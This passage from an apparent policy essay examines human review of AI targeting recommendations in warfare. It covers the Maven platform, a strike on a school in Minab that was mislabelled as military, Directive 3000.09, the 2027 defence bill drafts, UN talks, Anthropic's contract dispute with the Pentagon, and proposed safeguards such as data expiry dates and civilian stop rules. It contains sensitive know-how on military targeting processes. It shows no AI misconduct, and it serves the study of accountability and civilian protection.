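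Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, defend human judgement on broader grounds. A targeting system may correctly identify soldiers whom an army can lawfully attack, but miss a reason to spare them. Wood and Rebera argue that an experienced person of good character can see such reasons, and that nobody could write this ability down as a set of rules. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical response to the 2020 experiment, also recommends thinking about proportionality in terms of virtue, after concluding that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance.

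The experiments make this defence harder to maintain. If good judgement means seeing what a situation requires, experts judging the same situation should not disagree so much. A defender could answer that legal expertise is not the same as good character, or that several answers can be reasonable. Either may be true, but a family's safety still depends on which reasonable officer is assigned the case.

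This objection does not defeat Woodcock's argument, which concerns what kind of act a proportionality judgement is, not whether people judge consistently. Two judges who give different sentences for the same crime are both still judging, and each can be asked for reasons. The experiments do undermine the further belief that a human decision will reliably protect civilians.

### Whether anyone can answer for an inconsistent judgement

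A commander who accepts 30 expected deaths can explain the strike's purpose, which alternatives the staff considered and why they rejected them. Others can check that explanation against the records and punish the commander if it is false or plainly inadequate. They can do this without an exact numerical weight for each death, because almost everyone would call a hundred deaths excessive for a trivial gain. Wood and Rebera point out that a machine cannot bear this kind of moral responsibility.

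Disagreement does weaken accountability, though. If honest experts would accept anything from 5 to 50 civilian deaths for the same target, a court will hesitate to condemn a commander who accepted 45. Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, therefore argues that reviewers should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation afterwards, where it is easier to judge what a commander should have done.

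Accountability may also improve the decisions themselves. Schori-Eyal and colleagues studied Israeli civilians and soldiers and suggest that expecting to be held accountable, together with expecting to feel ashamed, can lead people to make more moral decisions about enemy civilians. They say the findings need replication.

People can answer for a judgement only if they made it. An officer who checked only that a strike was under a fixed limit on civilian deaths, as Israeli officers reportedly did with junior suspects in Gaza, could explain the limit but not why killing this particular suspect was worth ten other deaths. The same would be true of a commander who accepted a program's rating of "proportionate" without forming their own view.

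Software would at least treat similar cases alike, so the risk to a family would depend less on which officer made the decision. But that consistency would come from whoever chose the coefficient, who would in effect be judging thousands of strikes without seeing any of them. A less ambitious program could flag decisions that differ from earlier ones and prompt the commander for an explanation. This might catch careless or vengeful decisions, but if the earlier decisions were too permissive, it would put pressure on cautious officers instead.

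### Forecasting harm and accepting it

Predicting how many civilians a strike will kill is a different task from deciding whether those deaths are acceptable. A prediction can be checked if someone counts the dead after the strike. If software predicts four deaths and investigators find 42, engineers can use the error to improve the software. No later finding shows in the same way that four deaths were acceptable, so software can learn to make that decision only by copying people's judgements.

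Elad-Strenger and colleagues made a similar separation in their surveys, measuring both how many deaths participants would accept and how many they thought were unavoidable. Disagreements about what is unavoidable are about facts, so better forecasts could narrow them. For example, an officer who learns that a smaller bomb would spare the building next door may no longer have to decide whether its residents' deaths are acceptable.

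Software can also help to predict part of the military advantage. In the experiment about the Taliban meeting, the chances of 45 and 90 per cent are forecasts. An air force could check such figures against the results of many strikes, but it could not check whether the better chance is worth 180 more lives.

The line between forecasting harm and judging whether it is acceptable is easy to blur, because a forecast has to leave something out. Suppose one strike is certain to kill ten people, while another has a 90 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 10 per cent chance of killing a hundred. Both average ten deaths. A commander may reasonably regard the two strikes differently, but cannot do so if the screen shows only the average, in which case whoever designed the screen has made part of the moral decision.

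A program used in Gaza showed a green light for buildings it estimated to be mostly empty, which presented that estimate as though it were permission to consider bombing. Showing the estimated number of people, the margin of error and the age of the data would have made the officer's decision harder and given the officer a reason to find out who was inside.

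## Rules and proposals for human review

The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it does not specify how long a review should last, how recent the data must be or what an officer must see before approving a strike. Governments, UN bodies and campaign groups have proposed more detailed rules. Many of these concern weapons that select their own targets, so they may not apply to software that only recommends targets.

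### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's main policy on human judgement is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. People must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they do not have to steer it.

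Pentagon policy generally requires two senior reviews of new autonomous weapons, one before development and one before use in the field. The Pentagon can waive both for urgent military need. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision of the policy added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits. The reviews assess a type of weapon, so they do not check any particular target.

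The directive's scope clause, reproduced in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions. A Tomahawk missile is a guided munition, but Maven is a planning platform that serves many weapons and headquarters. Maven is arguably covered too, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions finding possible targets, pointing them out to operators and ranking them, all of which Maven reportedly does. But the definition treats these as functions of a weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or set specific protocols for testing it.

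The directive might not have prevented the strike in Minab even if it had covered Maven. If officers chose the target and the missile flew to the coordinates they supplied, people decided to use force. The directive does not require them to check first what a building is.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

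Several people had tried to influence the new text. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software-run process leading from detection to attack should count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a more limited update of the existing definitions. In a June letter, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or targeting recommendations. He also questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks.

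If the Pentagon adopted CSIS's view, a system like Maven might need senior approval and more testing. Testers could then discover that the platform did not show how old a record was, but not which of its thousands of records were wrong.

### International commitments and proposals

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers military AI in general, including decision support, but is not legally binding. The endorsing states agree that people who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits and resist automation bias. They also agree that their defence staff should be able to audit its data sources and methods.

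Human Rights Watch criticises such commitments as "high-level and abstract" and warns that vague talk of responsibility can obscure duties that states already have under international law. The criticism seems fair for a single approval, because an officer could complete the training, understand the software's general limits and still approve a strike based on a ten-year-old record.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has paid more attention to decision support. In March 2024 it published a report with the Geneva Academy, a legal research centre, on an expert consultation about AI in decisions to use force. According to Hudson, a political analyst who wrote an opinion essay on Maven, the Red Cross recommends reviewing attacks afterwards, and re-testing or suspending AI systems if there are concerns about their reliability, safety or legality. These recommendations do not bind states,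 and they help most after someone has noticed a problem.

In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, a personal view on the Red Cross's law blog, Viveros Álvarez (2024) argues that states should review decision-support systems as rigorously as new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon or method of warfare would break international law. Viveros Álvarez doubts that such reviews would be enough, because AI can fail in situations its designers did not foresee. For example, after fighters misuse one school bus, a system might treat all school buses as targets. Lawyers reviewing a system could insist that it display the age of its data, but somebody would still have to update the data.

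The most demanding proposal is from Human Rights Watch, whose June 2026 briefing calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The briefing covers decision support and leaves autonomous weapons to separate proposals. Before lifting the moratorium, states would have to stop using unreliable data and make the systems explainable and traceable. They would also have to limit the speed and scale of operations to what users can mentally process, and ensure that every use of force followed an informed and deliberate decision.

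A moratorium would not have corrected the record in Minab, since planners could have copied the same label by hand. It might have helped indirectly if it had reduced the number of targets planners could prepare for the first day. The rule against unreliable data addresses the problem more directly, but it works only if someone knows that a record is unreliable. A moratorium could still let the military use AI to look for mistakes, because a program that flags a possible school gives people a reason to hold back and would not be the basis for an attack.

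Human Rights Watch wrote the briefing for informal exchanges in Geneva under UN General Assembly resolution 80/58 of December 2025. The resolution is about AI "in the military domain", which could cover everything from logistics to targeting. It is not binding and sets no conditions for approving a strike. Human Rights Watch wants the discussions to focus on the most dangerous uses, which seems sensible because a rule that suited both logistics and targeting would have to be very general.

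Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons are closer to producing rules. After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing these rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

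The new rules will probably not cover software that leaves the decision to a person. They could give armies a reason to keep someone in the process who approves almost everything, since this would exempt the system. Dorsey and Bo urge regulators to consider decision-support software as well as autonomous weapons.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could pass a law extending Pentagon policy to algorithmic recommendations. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon one year after the bill became law to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies so that they cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The draft includes systems for operational planning, target development, weaponeering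 and recommending attacks, so it would almost certainly cover Maven.

The draft leaves most of the details to the Pentagon. The new policies would have to set requirements for approving and testing systems, training users, allowing operators to intervene, and making decisions auditable and traceable. The Pentagon would also have to review approved systems periodically. But the draft does not require anyone to review the target records that those systems use, so a system could meet every requirement and still display an outdated label.

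The draft would not require the Pentagon to suspend any operation while it wrote the new policies. The preceding section, Section 1512, sets a goal of making new AI models available on the Pentagon's main platforms within 30 days of their public release. The committee would require security checks and compliance with existing testing rules, but a month leaves little time to study how a new model affects the people who use it.

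The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a more detailed version in June. According to Liang, the systems it covers would have to keep records of target selection data and logic, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses could include cases where a reviewer removed a school from a target list just before a strike. Records of such cases would help show how often reviewers catch mistakes. The committee assigned the Pentagon's testing office to check how the systems perform in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

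Neither version was law by the autumn. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the House amended its bill and passed it by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, so the final wording of section 1513 may differ from the May draft. In the Senate, an attempt to move towards debating the committee's bill failed on 14 July. On 15 October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's version.

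| Instrument | Status | Legally binding? | Covers recommendations? | Requirement at approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force, with an update ordered in June 2026 | No, but US forces must follow it | Probably not | "Appropriate" human judgement |
| Political Declaration | Endorsed by more than 50 states | No | Yes | Trained users who know the system's limits |
| Red Cross recommendations | Advice to states | No | Yes | Re-test or suspend a system that raises concerns |
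| Human Rights Watch briefing | Proposal | No | Yes | No AI basis for targeting until safeguards exist |
| UN resolution 80/58 | Adopted in December 2025 | No | Yes | None |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Experts have two years to draft rules | Undecided | Probably not | None yet |
| House bill, section 1513 | Not law by mid-October 2026 | Would bind the Pentagon | Yes | For the Pentagon to decide |

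### Limits set by contract

A software supplier can also restrict how a military uses its product. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose Claude model was part of Maven, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using the model for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

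The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Commanders also need to know that their software will work in a war. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human involvement, and that AI makes it possible to monitor people on a scale that existing law was not written for.

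The Pentagon's argument has merit because voters can remove a government but not a company's executives. But a company may know its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and refusing to sell it for a particular use is different from switching it off during a battle. A contract can also impose a limit long before Congress or a UN conference agrees on one. The main weakness of contractual limits as a protection for civilians is that the military can switch to another supplier, as the Pentagon did.

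Neither of Anthropic's two safeguards covered target recommendations that a person approves, so US forces could have used Claude to help rank an outdated target without violating either one. A contract could have required the platform to display the age of each record, but the public dispute was about other uses.

The June memorandum made such limits harder to impose. LexBlog's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reports that contracts must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system, disable it or materially change it. According to Crowell & Moring's publication of the same title, agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. These rules protect troops from a supplier that withdraws its software at a critical moment. But a supplier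 that found a dangerous fault would have to persuade the military to stop using the system.

### Would the old label have come to light?

One way to judge more specific rules for reviewing targets is to ask whether reviewers following them would have discovered, before the strike, that the "military" building in Minab was a school.

**A minimum review time** would probably not have been enough. If the reviewer reads only the target's file and the file mislabels the target, 30 minutes is little better than 20 seconds. Eight hours of surveillance were not enough in Kabul. A minimum would still prevent the quickest approvals and give reviewers with doubts time to call someone. It would also limit the number of strikes less than commanders might fear. Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock, each spending half an hour on a target, could approve 960 targets a day, almost as many as US forces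 struck on the first day of the war with Iran.

**An expiry date on target data** would have had a much better chance. Each record would show when someone last confirmed the building's use, and after a fixed period the software would withhold the target until someone checked again. The label in Minab had probably been wrong since about 2016, so even a five-year limit should have forced a check before 2026. An expired record would also give reviewers reason to doubt the building's use, which would trigger the treaty presumption that it is civilian. Under the published US rules, by contrast, commands should delete a target's old protected record after 12 months, but its military label has no time limit.

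An invented example suggests that a large military could regularly check its records of military buildings. Suppose a database lists 10,000 such buildings, of which 20 become civilian each year. After ten years without checks, 200 labels are wrong. If analysts check every building once a year, spreading the work evenly, and every check is correct, only about ten labels are wrong at any time. At half an hour per building, this takes 5,000 hours a year, or the work of about three full-time analysts.

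The rule would fail if analysts could renew a record with one click, so they would have to name the evidence they had used. A new photograph would count only if somebody had studied it to determine how the building was being used.

**A second source for each site** would also have had a good chance of revealing the school, if that source was independent of the target database. The school's website contradicted the label, just as the Belgrade phone book contradicted the coordinates for the supply agency's headquarters.

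The effect of the rule depends largely on how it treats a site about which the other source has no information. If the rule only requires that nothing contradicts the label, a village clinic mislabelled as military will remain a target if it has no website. If the rule requires evidence of current military use, the clinic will come off the list, but so will some real military buildings that leave few traces. The stricter rule is better for fixed sites that analysts can investigate in peacetime. For a mobile radar, a recent image and an intercepted signal might be enough.

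**A log of what the reviewer saw** would help investigators establish who was responsible, though it would not have exposed the label by itself. Reviewers who expect an investigator to read the log may also be more careful. The Senate committee's requirement to record target selection data and logic would provide part of such a log, but a system can record every calculation without recording what was on the screen. Investigators would need to know if the date of the last check was in the database but hidden from the reviewer.

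A log could do more if the reviewer had to enter, before approval, what the building was, when someone had last checked and what evidence they had used. An empty field would then stop the process, as an expiry date would. A box marked "verified" would be much weaker, because a busy officer could tick it for every target.

Hudson proposes a **"civilian stop rule"** that would temporarily suspend the system in comparable missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm. An independent review would then examine the data and approval process, and the public would receive an explanation of the system's role. Hudson compares the rule to an "error budget" in software engineering, where a company stops releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level. Because the suspension would follow a grave error, it would come too late for the first victims.

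Such a rule might have protected people elsewhere in Iran. A US assessment pointed to American responsibility within a week of the Minab strike, when most of the campaign's strikes were still to come. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 strikes. But if only the software had been suspended, planners could have kept using the same records with slower tools. The suspension would also have to cover the faulty data, for example by pausing strikes on every fixed target whose use nobody had recently confirmed.

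An enemy might fake evidence of a massacre to make an opponent suspend its targeting system. Limiting the suspension to similar targets and setting a short deadline for deciding whether to continue it would reduce this danger. Human Rights Watch argues that withdrawing a system later is no substitute for testing it before use, because the people harmed in the meantime have served as test subjects.

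### The objection about speed

Most of these rules would slow attacks, which could let a missile launcher escape or get soldiers killed. Human Rights Watch describes Project ASGARD, a prototype that British forces tested in Estonia in 2025. Its supporters said it could shorten the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. If an opponent has such a system, an army that spends half an hour on every target may lose most of its chances to strike first.

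Human Rights Watch replies that attackers cannot excuse themselves with time pressure they created. This only partly answers the objection, because a force under rocket fire has not chosen its deadline. Using different procedures for different types of target would answer more of it. Analysts can confirm the use of a fixed building months before a war, so requiring an expiry date or a second source need not delay the attack. This mostly requires peacetime staff, which is easier to justify than a delay in combat but also easier for a government to cut. Cases involving moving launchers or troops under fire need a faster procedure that uses recent sensor data instead of a long search through records.

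Officers could use any exception for urgent cases to strike targets that could have waited. Congress could require them to record why each target was urgent, and have someone outside the command examine a random sample. If many of the sampled targets were buildings that had been on the list for years, the exception would need tighter limits.
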